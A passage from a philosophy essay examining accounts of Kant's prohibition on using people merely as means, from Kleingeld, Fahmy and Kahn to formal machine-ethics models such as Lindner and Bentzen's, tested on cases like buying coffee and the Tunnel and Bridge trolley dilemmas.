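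In 2024 Kleingeld suggested, somewhat tentatively, how to get from a prohibition on maxims to verdicts on outward actions. On her suggestion, an action is strictly wrong if people can perform it *only* by using others merely as means. Her example is a surgeon who takes organs from an unsuspecting healthy person. The surgeon uses that person merely as a means, whether the aim is to make money or to save five patients. But an honest customer can pay for coffee without using anyone merely as a means. So when the gangster pays for his coffee, his outward action accords with duty, like that of Kant's shopkeeper, even though his maxim is impermissible. Kleingeld therefore doesn't have to conclude that he should have left without the coffee or without paying.

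This test needs a small change. Suppose someone forges a donor's signature, and a careful surgeon who doesn't know this takes a kidney from a man who never agreed to give it. Like Immanuela, she doesn't use him merely as a means. Since this is possible, the test does not prohibit taking an organ from an unsuspecting person. We can fix this by asking what someone who knew the relevant facts could do. A surgeon who knew about the forgery could not take the kidney without using the man merely as a means, but an honest customer who knew everything about the coffee seller could still buy coffee from her without using her merely as a means.

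With this repair, Kleingeld can keep an absolute prohibition and still agree with Parfit that it was all right for the gangster to pay. Cases involving much kinder people are more worrying for her. A customer might never have thought about consent as a matter of principle, but be fond of the coffee seller and hate to take anything from her against her will. Fondness rather than a moral principle limits how this customer uses the seller, so on Kleingeld's definition the customer, like the gangster, uses the seller merely as a means. On Parfit's account she doesn't, because he counts concern for a person as well as moral belief.

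Kleingeld could reply that fondness is unreliable and that the customer might behave differently towards a seller she disliked. That is a fair criticism of the customer's character, but it doesn't show that she is merely using this seller. The definition is hard to revise to avoid that verdict. If any stable commitment to consent were enough, whatever the motive, then a dictator with a lasting preference for volunteers would also count as not treating them merely as a means.

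## Does the principle explain wrongness, or only name it?

In *Never Merely as a Means*, Melissa Fahmy argues that we use someone merely as a means only when our use of them violates a duty we owe them. The customer who is fond of the coffee seller owes her the price of the coffee and pays it, so the customer doesn't use her merely as a means. Whether the customer pays out of fondness, principle or laziness makes no difference. Even Parfit's gangster seems not to treat the seller merely as a means, as long as he pays. On this view, consent matters only when it could release us from the duty at stake.

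### Duties that consent cannot lift

Fahmy takes the underlying distinction from Tadros. A duty is *consent-sensitive* if the person we owe it to can release us by consenting. For example, I may not drive your car or massage your back unless you consent. A duty is *consent-insensitive* if no one's consent can release us from it. According to an old legal maxim, nobody who consents suffers a wrong, which would mean that we have no consent-insensitive duties to one another. Fahmy uses two cases to argue that we do.

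In the first case, someone kills you for a purpose of his own, with your free and informed consent. Tadros suggests that your consent can't make this permissible if killing yourself for the same purpose would violate a duty to yourself. Fahmy adds Kant's view that people have dignity, a worth above any price, because they are capable of morality. On her account, we violate a duty to ourselves if we damage this capacity or deny our standing as other people's equals. Suicide destroys the capacity. So if you may not kill yourself for some optional purpose, no one else may kill you for it either, even with your consent. Fahmy allows for exceptions, and perhaps Kant did too, since he left open whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself before he could harm anyone in his madness.

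The second case is disrespect. Kant says people must not forfeit the respect they can demand from everyone else, and Fahmy infers that they can't release others from the duty to show it. Someone who ridicules a willing victim to distract from his own failings therefore uses the victim merely as a means.

On Kleingeld's account, a killer does not use his victim merely as a means if he would have stopped, on principle, had the victim refused. Kleingeld could still condemn him for failing to treat the victim as an end. Fahmy replies that "merely as a means" is supposed to pick out wrongful ways of using people, and that this killer wrongs his victim by using him.

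Killing is a more persuasive case than ridicule. If a comedian's friends insult him on stage for money, with his full agreement, few people would say that they use him merely as a means. Fahmy could answer that his agreement turns the insults into a game, so that nobody disrespects him. But then consent does affect whether ridicule is wrong.

Basing duties to others on duties to ourselves is also risky. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* notes that Kant thought gluttons use themselves merely as means. If he was right, a restaurant owner who profits from serving a glutton a fifth course may also be using him merely as a means, which is hard to believe.

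### A definition that fits every verdict

On Fahmy's definition, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and this use violates a duty that X owes to Y. The duty may be consent-sensitive or consent-insensitive. For the first condition, she accepts Kerstein's 2013 definition of using.

This account works very well on the cases that defeat other accounts. The passer-by in the park uses the jogger, but he owes an unconscious person care, and he gives it. In an example from Pallikkathayil, you look out of the window to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats. You use them without asking, but you violate no duty to them unless people have some claim to privacy on a public street. The slave-owner who lets his slaves rest at midday still violates his duties to them, and the false promisor who first makes sure that the lender can afford the loss still violates his duty to the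 lender.

But Fahmy's definition would fit just as well if our verdicts were the opposite. Suppose two people disagree about opening the trap-door in Bridge. One thinks we owe White a duty not to drop her in front of the train, and the other thinks we have no such duty when five lives are at stake. Both can accept the definition, and it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind. O'Neill's test was open to refutation, because we could compare its implications about the jogger with what we already believed. We couldn't refute Fahmy's definition in this way, because any surprising verdict would lead us to revise our list of duties rather than the definition.

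With this definition, the Mere Means Principle means only that it is wrong to use people in ways that violate our duties to them. Nobody would deny that, whatever they thought about Bridge. The definition also makes it less interesting to ask whether the prohibition is absolute. If acting against an outweighed duty doesn't count as violating it, then killing Green to save a million people may violate no duty, and an absolute prohibition would allow it. If it does count, the prohibition is only pro tanto, and we need to know how strong each duty is before we can apply it.

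The definition fits our verdicts better than it fits the ordinary meaning of "merely as a means". Suppose I borrow your bicycle until five o'clock and ride it for ten minutes longer. I have violated a duty to you, and Fahmy thinks that someone who takes another person's property uses its owner. But it would be absurd for you to complain that I had used you merely as a means.

### Getting the duties from the other half of the formula

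Fahmy accepts much of this difficulty. She says we have to know some of our duties before we can tell who uses whom merely as a means, and she compares this with wrongful coercion. To tell whether X wrongfully coerced Y, we need to know what they owe each other, not just that X threatened Y and that Y felt she had no choice. A shopkeeper who threatens to call the police unless a thief puts back a coat leaves him little choice, but does not wrong him. Nobody concludes that the idea of wrongful coercion is useless because we need to know such duties to apply it.

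Her more important reply is that the duties come from the other half of Kant's formula. She derived the duties not to kill and not to ridicule from the command to treat people as ends, and only then concluded that someone who violates these duties while using a person uses that person merely as a means. We can therefore derive our duties from the Formula of Humanity, though not from the Mere Means Principle alone. Here she follows Thomas Hill, who holds that treating people merely as means is just treating them as means without also treating them as ends.

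This defends Kant's formula better than it defends the principle. On Fahmy's account, killing a willing victim for profit is wrong because it destroys a being with dignity. Someone who had no use for the victim and shot him out of boredom would also destroy a being with dignity. Knowing that the first killer profited helps us identify the kind of wrong he committed, but we already knew why he shouldn't have killed.

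Use would matter more if we owed people some duties that only a user could violate. Perhaps we owe White a duty not to stop a train with her body, but no duty to keep a train out of her tunnel. Whether we use her would then explain why we may kill her in Tunnel but not in Bridge. But Fahmy assumes such duties in her definition. To derive the duty to White, she would have to show that treating White as an end rules out using her body to save five people. The command to treat people as ends is no clearer about that than Chappell's Full Appreciation Principle.

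*The Prohibition of instrumentalization* argues more generally that we can't properly understand the prohibition in terms of violating someone's dignity. It also rejects Kant's own view and Parfit's, and sketches an alternative on which we wrongly instrumentalize someone only if she has *no* reason to consent to how we are using her. This avoids the circle, since we can ask what reasons she has without first asking what we owe her. But it seems much too permissive. The healthy patient in hospital for routine tests has some reason to give his organs to five dying people, so on this view the surgeon who takes them against his will would not wrongly instrumentalize him.

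### Kahn's proposal to define nothing

Samuel Kahn agrees with Fahmy that philosophers were wrong to look for the answer in consent, but he doesn't want to replace it with anything else. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he objects, among other things, that Kant condemned consensual sex outside marriage and that *einstimmen* rarely means "consent".

He also criticises Michael Rohlf's version of rational consent, on which people can rationally consent to an action exactly when its maxim could be a universal law. An action would then use someone merely as a means exactly when its maxim failed this test. But if Kant's formulas are equivalent, as Rohlf's account assumes, an action violates the *whole* Formula of Humanity exactly when its maxim fails the same test. Nobody could then violate the formula without using someone merely as a means. Yet Kant's comfortable man violates it by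 refusing to help others, and he uses no one merely as a means.

Kahn also cites the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant discusses our duties in most detail. If Kant had a consent test in mind, we would expect him to apply it there. According to Kahn, Kant instead usually goes straight from the formula to a particular duty, such as the duty not to be servile, and then raises possible exceptions. The passages on loans and servants that Kleingeld cites do mention consent, but they are about contracts, where we would expect it to matter. They don't show that Kant applied the same test everywhere.

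Philosophers who rely on consent argue in four steps: Kant's formula forbids using people merely as means; an action does this if and only if it fails the consent test; this action fails the test; so the formula forbids it. Kahn removes the test, so that we judge directly that the action uses someone merely as a means and conclude that the formula forbids it. To make this judgement, we have to interpret what the action means, given the agent's intentions, character, circumstances and culture. Lack of consent may help to explain why a particular action uses someone merely as a means, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to do so.

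Kahn denies that this leaves everything to intuition, arguing that applying a consent test also takes judgment, as Kant thought applying any principle does. That is true, but with a test people know what to look for. If two doctors disagree about whether a drug trial uses its subjects merely as means, under a consent test they at least know to find out what the subjects knew and whether they could refuse. On Kahn's view, they may have to compare their interpretations of the whole situation, with no agreed way of telling whose is better.

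Culture makes this harder. Kahn says the meaning of duelling, child labour, capital punishment and the treatment of the elderly has varied between times and places. His model is the US Supreme Court, which interprets the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishment" by evolving standards of decency, and in 2005 ended the execution of people for crimes they committed as juveniles. But nobody has the authority to settle what counts as treating someone "merely" as a means, as the Court does to settle what counts as cruel in American law.

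Kahn also answers Parfit's charge that the principle explains nothing, pointing out that a moral principle can have explanatory value without explaining all wrong acts, or even many of them. This is fair as a general point, but Parfit's complaint was more specific. Buying coffee isn't wrong just because the customer regards the seller as a tool, and a little concern for the victim doesn't make a serious wrong permissible. If these examples are right, the attitude Parfit describes doesn't explain even a few wrong acts.

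### Leaving it to political institutions

Pallikkathayil's proposal does give someone the authority to settle disputes. On her account, we can't say which actions use people merely as means until we know what rights people have, and these depend on actual political decisions. Fahmy calls this observation ground-breaking and presents her own view as consistent with it.

Pallikkathayil draws on Kant's political philosophy, in which people may sometimes use force on others who object. They may defend themselves where no state exists and compel others to join them in setting one up. Once there is a state, its officers may enforce the laws and punish criminals. A police officer can't make an arrest depend on the suspect's agreement, and an adequate account of the prohibition on treating people merely as means shouldn't require that agreement.

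Politics might have to supply some of the answers. For example, a hospital might want to take organs from people who have died without leaving instructions, or a walker might want to cross a farmer's field. In each case, several rules would be compatible with everyone's dignity, so we can't choose between them by thinking about dignity alone. Once a legislature has chosen a rule, the walker may violate the farmer's rights by climbing the fence. The same act could then use a farmer merely as a means in one country but not in another. This is no stranger than the fact that theft depends on local property law.

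Many states have given slave-owners legal rights over their slaves. If the law alone determined what rights people had, an owner who obeyed it would not violate his slaves' rights. Pallikkathayil avoids this conclusion because, on her account, we also treat people merely as means if we express the denial of their equal standing. That condemns slavery under any law. But it settles one of the clearest cases by relying on a moral idea of equality rather than on institutions.

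Someone can accept the prohibition and still be wrong about whose humanity counts, as Kant was. Kleingeld points out that around the time Kant wrote the *Groundwork*, he defended the enslavement of indigenous Americans and sub-Saharan Africans, citing supposed deficits in their capacity for thought and action. (She thinks there is good reason to believe he gave up this racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s.) A better definition of "merely" would not have corrected his mistake.

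### Do the words add anything?

If the duties come from the command to treat people as ends, the words "merely as a means" may seem unnecessary. Allen Wood comes close to this view. He denies that any concrete duty follows from the words and, as Kleingeld quotes him, holds that they play "no role whatever" in the content of the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this view some support. For Kant, we treat people permissibly if and only if we treat them as ends in themselves, so someone who always does that needs no separate warning against using people merely as means.

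Kleingeld's reply relies on how Kant divides his four examples. Kant treats suicide and false promising as using a person, but not neglecting one's talents or refusing to help others. If the formula told us only to promote humanity as an end, this division would make no sense, because the people in all four examples fail to do that. Kant also repeats the prohibition on using people merely as means in later works, where he connects it with contracts and with the duty to respect others.

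This shows that Wood's "no role whatever" is too strong as a claim about Kant, but not that the words *explain* why the first two people act wrongly. Wood could accept the division and still say that all four act wrongly because they fail to treat someone as an end, two of them by using a person and two in other ways.

Some of Kant's uses of the phrase also suggest that he decided an act was wrong and then labelled it. He holds that people who lie, kill themselves or defile themselves by lust treat *themselves* merely as means. Kerstein remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is hard to see how. When I lie to you, I may well be using you, but it is unclear in what sense I am using myself.

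Kant's division does mark a real difference between the borrower and the comfortable man. The borrower gains from the presence of the person he wrongs, since he would have no money without the lender, while the comfortable man would lose nothing if the stranger in distress weren't there. Many people resent being exploited more than being ignored. The complaint "He failed to treat me as an end" omits this difference. A defender of the principle needs to show that the difference affects how wrong an act is, or how much good could justify it, as Quinn tried to do for harm.

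### Obstacles, irrelevant people and enemies

Each wrong that involves no use of anyone makes it less likely that use explains why we may not mistreat people. Mieth and Rosenthal (2022) describe several such wrongs in *Blind Spots in the Formula of Humanity*. We can treat people as *irrelevant*, for example by ignoring someone in dire need or driving as if nobody else were on the road. We can also treat them as *obstacles*. If you spread lies about a rival for a job, you have no use for her and would be happier if she didn't exist. The managers at Minamata also had no use for the people they poisoned.

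Mieth and Rosenthal suggest that Kant's distinction between persons and things covers more of these wrongs than his distinction between ends and means. A thing may help us, get in our way or make no difference to us, and we can treat a person like any of these kinds of thing.

But even this wider distinction doesn't cover malice. A man who humiliates an old enemy for pleasure doesn't treat her as a tool or an obstacle, and he isn't indifferent to her. Kant's false promisor would be just as happy to get the money from a machine or find it in the street, but the malicious man needs a victim who can suffer as a person, and in this sense he takes her very seriously. Mieth and Rosenthal say that he treats her as a *negative end*, because harming her is his ultimate purpose.

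Kant might have replied that the malicious person does use his victim, as a means to his own satisfaction. He thought that everyone who acts on inclination, rather than from respect for the moral law, is ultimately pursuing their own happiness. Mieth and Rosenthal object that an inclination is not always about the person who has it. Someone who helps a friend out of compassion wants the friend to be better off, and someone who hates may want his victim to suffer even at great cost to himself. They admit that much malice comes from self-love, as when people belittle others to feel superior. The reply would also make the principle much less informative, because it implies that we use people whenever we do anything to them that we want to do.

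Martin Sticker (2025) argues in *Treating as a Mere Enemy* that Kant's formula should also strictly forbid treating people as *mere enemies*, which means mistreating them because we see them as dangerous or as worse than useless to us. This can include murder and genocide, but also exclusion and marginalisation. He finds two types of enemy in the ideology that precedes atrocities, devils and vermin. The propagandist who calls people vermin doesn't want to use them, and it would be strange to criticise genocide by saying that the killers treated their victims merely as means. Killers sometimes do that too, for instance when they work prisoners to exhaustion before killing them.

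Kleingeld can accept all of this, since she never claimed that the prohibition covers every wrong, and she takes the command to treat people as ends to cover the rest. But if we added "never merely as an obstacle", "never as irrelevant" and "never as an enemy" to Kant's formula, we would need that same command to explain why violating each of these prohibitions is wrong. It would then be hard to see why we would not also need it to explain why treating someone merely as a means is wrong.

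People can even be wronged because nobody will use them. In the British and German research project *Towards a Kantian Realm of Ends and Means*, Mieth, Sticker, Garrath Williams and Ewa Wyrębska studied exclusion and paternalism as ways of denying people the chance to act as means for others. An employer who turns away every disabled applicant, out of contempt or misplaced kindness, doesn't use any of them, but they could reasonably complain that he wouldn't let them be useful.

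## Does putting the principle into formal logic make it precise enough?

Most definitions of "merely as a means" rely on the reader's judgement, for instance about whether someone's consent is genuine or which duties we owe each other. A computer program needs definitions it can apply mechanically. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) supplied such definitions for the whole Formula of Humanity (Kant's "second formulation"), so that robots and other artificial agents could use it to judge actions. They say they were not trying to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant. They take his central idea to be that everyone our action affects must be part of its goal.

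### The model

To describe a situation, a modeller lists the possible actions, their consequences, the background conditions and the people who matter morally, including the agent, then writes equations for what leads to what. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, the light goes on if I press the switch and the bulb isn't broken, and I can read my book if the light is on. The modeller also chooses the goals of each action, and records whom each action or consequence affects and whether the effect is positive or negative.

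In this model, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers call the first a *but-for* cause of the second. Pressing the switch is a but-for cause of my being able to read. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that this definition fails in some cases. If I shoot someone who is about to die of poison anyway, my shot is not a but-for cause of the death.

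They then define three ways of treating a person:

- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects that person negatively.
- On Reading 1, an action treats a person *as a means* if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and is a but-for cause of one of the action's goals.
- On Reading 2, an action treats a person *as a means* if the action, or anything it causes, affects that person, whether or not this contributes to a goal.

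An action is permissible if and only if, for every person p, Means(p) → End(p), so whoever is a means must also be an end. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what we ordinarily mean by treating someone as a means and Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics, and they let the modeller choose between them.

These definitions are exact enough for a computer to apply. Lindner and Bentzen built them into a software library called HERA, which takes a causal model and returns "True" or "False" for whether an action is permissible. But *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that a human has to build the model beforehand, and that the agent can't revise it when circumstances change.

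### What the definitions imply about Kant's examples

In the suicide example, Bob wants to die because he is in pain. His action affects him and causes his death, which is his goal, so he is a means on both readings. Lindner and Bentzen hold that death cannot benefit Bob because it destroys him, so he is not an end and the rule forbids suicide. If Bob amputates his leg to survive, the amputation harms him, but his goal, survival, benefits him. He is then both a means and an end, so the rule permits the amputation.

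The suicide verdict depends on treating death as Bob's goal. If his goal is to stop being in pain, and the modeller counts this as good for him, suicide has the same structure as the amputation and the rule permits it. Lindner and Bentzen could reply that nobody benefits from being free of pain once they no longer exist. That is a reasonable view, but the modeller has to accept or reject it before the program can give an answer.

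The rule also forbids Kant's false promise. Bob borrows $100 from Alice, falsely promising to repay it, and his goal is to keep the money. This goal affects her negatively, so under the rule he does not treat her as an end. Any scruples he has about bankrupting her make no difference, and here the rule does better than Parfit's Rough Definition. But if Bob's goal is instead to fund medical research that will benefit Alice, and keeping her money is only a means to it, then none of his goals affects her negatively and one affects her positively. The rule therefore permits him to lie to her.

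The rule needs a further principle to cover Kant's example of the comfortable man who refuses to help others. In Lindner and Bentzen's version, Bob lets Alice drown, and the rule permits this on both readings because he isn't using her. They add that, among permissible actions, we should choose one whose goals benefit the most people, which requires Bob to save Alice. But this principle considers only how many people benefit, not how much. If Bob could give sweets to two children instead, he would have to do that and let Alice drown.

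Even the first verdict on the drowning depends on how we write the equation. Lindner and Bentzen wrote that Alice drowns if there is an accident and Bob does not *rescue* her. The program tests whether his refraining causes her death by removing the refraining and leaving everything else as it was, including the absence of a rescue. Alice still drowns, so refraining is not a but-for cause. Suppose we instead write that she drowns if there is an accident and Bob *refrains*. This seems equivalent, since he must do one or the other, but now refraining causes her death, and Reading 2 forbids it.

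Lindner and Bentzen admit that they can't handle Kant's remaining example, neglecting one's talents. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Both goals benefit Bob and neither harms anyone, so the rule permits both, and the additional principle doesn't favour either. They could have added an audience who would benefit from his art, but they rightly don't, because Kant thought people owe it to *themselves* to develop their talents.

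### Buying a cup of coffee

In another of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see her so thrilled. Alice's pleasure helps Bob achieve his goal but isn't part of it, so the rule forbids the gift, even though it harms nobody. If Bob also has Alice's happiness as a goal, the rule permits the gift. Lindner and Bentzen say this shows how demanding Kant's principle is. Taxi passengers, for example, would need to have the driver's earning money as one of their goals.

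The same definitions forbid most people from buying coffee. Lindner and Bentzen don't discuss this case, but we can model it in their terms:

- **Action:** the customer pays.
- **Consequences:** if the customer pays, the seller receives the money; if she receives the money, the customer gets coffee.
- **Effects:** receiving the money affects the seller positively, and getting coffee affects the customer positively.
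- **Goal:** the customer gets coffee.

The seller is a means on Reading 1 because the payment affects her and the customer would not get coffee without it. She is also a means on Reading 2, which requires only that the payment affect her. But the customer's only goal is the coffee, and his having it does nothing for her, so she is not an end, and both readings forbid the purchase.

Unlike Parfit's gangster, this customer may be an honest man who would never steal and would rush to help if the seller collapsed, but who is thinking only about coffee. The model doesn't represent what he would do in other circumstances. The rule that condemns him is already precise, so more exact definitions would not help.

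Suppose we add the seller's receiving the money to the customer's goals. She is now an end, and the rule permits the purchase. But if we treat the payment as a single event that benefits her and leaves him poorer, one of his goals now affects him negatively. He is then a means but not an end, and the rule forbids him to buy coffee because he treats himself merely as a means. We can avoid this by splitting the payment into two events, his losing the money and her gaining it, and making only her gain a goal.

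If steps towards a goal counted as goals themselves, the rule would permit buying the coffee, since anyone who pays on purpose arguably wants the seller to have the money, at least as a step towards getting the coffee. It would also permit the flowers, contrary to what Lindner and Bentzen say, because Bob wants Alice to be thrilled as a step towards pleasing Celia. A very strict Kantian might accept the verdicts against both the coffee and the flowers as criticisms of people's maxims. But Lindner and Bentzen want robots to use the rule to decide what to do, and a robot that followed it would refuse to fetch its owner a coffee unless someone had programmed it with the goal of the seller making money.

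Adding goals doesn't help Kerstein's tennis player. She wants to finish first, which is bad for her opponent, so one of her goals affects him negatively no matter how much she also wants him to enjoy the match.

### Tunnel and Bridge

Lindner and Bentzen discuss a case like Parfit's Tunnel, with a tram and a lever. In a shorter version of their paper, also with the same title, Bentzen and Lindner (2018) state the results explicitly. On Reading 1, we may pull the lever, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five. On Reading 2, we may not, because pulling it affects that person, who gains nothing from our goal.

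They don't apply the definitions to Bridge, where we can stop the train only by dropping White in front of it. Opening the trap-door causes her to hit the train, which harms her and triggers the brake. She is therefore a means on both readings, and since no goal of ours benefits her, both readings forbid opening the trap-door. So Reading 1 agrees with the majority view of both cases, without mentioning attitudes, consent or duties.

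But this result depends on recording the *impact* as what harms White. In their own model of the tram, Lindner and Bentzen record only whether each person survives. If we do the same in Bridge, what harms White is her death and, as the debate about double effect showed, we don't need her to die. Then she is not a means on Reading 1, and we may open the trap-door.

We can also reverse the verdict on the lever. If we record that *pulling the lever* harms the person on the other track, then the same action harms this person and saves the five, so Reading 1 forbids it. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, warn against models in which killing someone is an intrinsic effect of pulling the lever, because this makes pulling the lever resemble shooting the person. They call the resemblance "a product of the formalisation". They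 prefer a model in which the action affects only the trolley's movement and the program derives who dies as a result. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether White is harmed by the impact or by the death.

### Other formal work

Lindner and Bentzen's model has no term for consent. If a surgeon amputates Bob's leg to save his life, the rule gives the same verdict whether he agreed or begged her to stop.

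*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) does include consent, in a principle of respect for autonomy. Roughly, we should not adopt a plan that we must rationally believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed is compatible with his plan, because he intended to cross only if no cars were coming. Buying coffee is also permitted, because the customer's plan is compatible with the seller's.

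Tunnel is harder for this principle, which appears to forbid both options. White presumably has plans that require her to stay alive, so switching the points violates her autonomy. But the paper also counts a driver's failure to brake for a pedestrian as a violation, so leaving the points alone seems to violate the autonomy of the five.

Other formalizations of Kant's prohibition are cruder. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a 2017 rule that forbids any action causing an event that involves at least one person and is not the action's aim. This rule forbids buying coffee unless the customer's aim is to pay the seller. Worse, it permits killing an enemy out of hatred if his death is the aim and the killing involves nobody else. Lindner and Bentzen's rule handles this case better, because a goal that harms the victim can't make him an end. *Toward equipping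 Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) models Kant's formula by counting it as morally bad to treat people as mere means. A program can store that principle, but it still needs a way to tell which actions treat people as mere means.

Some later researchers have formalized Kant's Formula of Universal Law instead. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented it in a program that constructs and checks proofs. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, developed another logic for it, partly because he considers it the most formal version of Kant's principle. The results of both systems also depend on how someone describes the action. Singh notes that a maxim of lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe" would pass the test, and Olson notes that murder might pass if we described it as destroying a collection of cells.

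Olson complains that Lindner and Bentzen rely on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". A more objective notion wouldn't be enough, since the payment for the coffee really does affect the seller. If we instead recorded only effects that *wrong* people, the seller would no longer be a means, and the rule would permit the purchase. But the modeller would have to know which effects wrong people before running the program, much as we need to know people's duties before applying Fahmy's definition.
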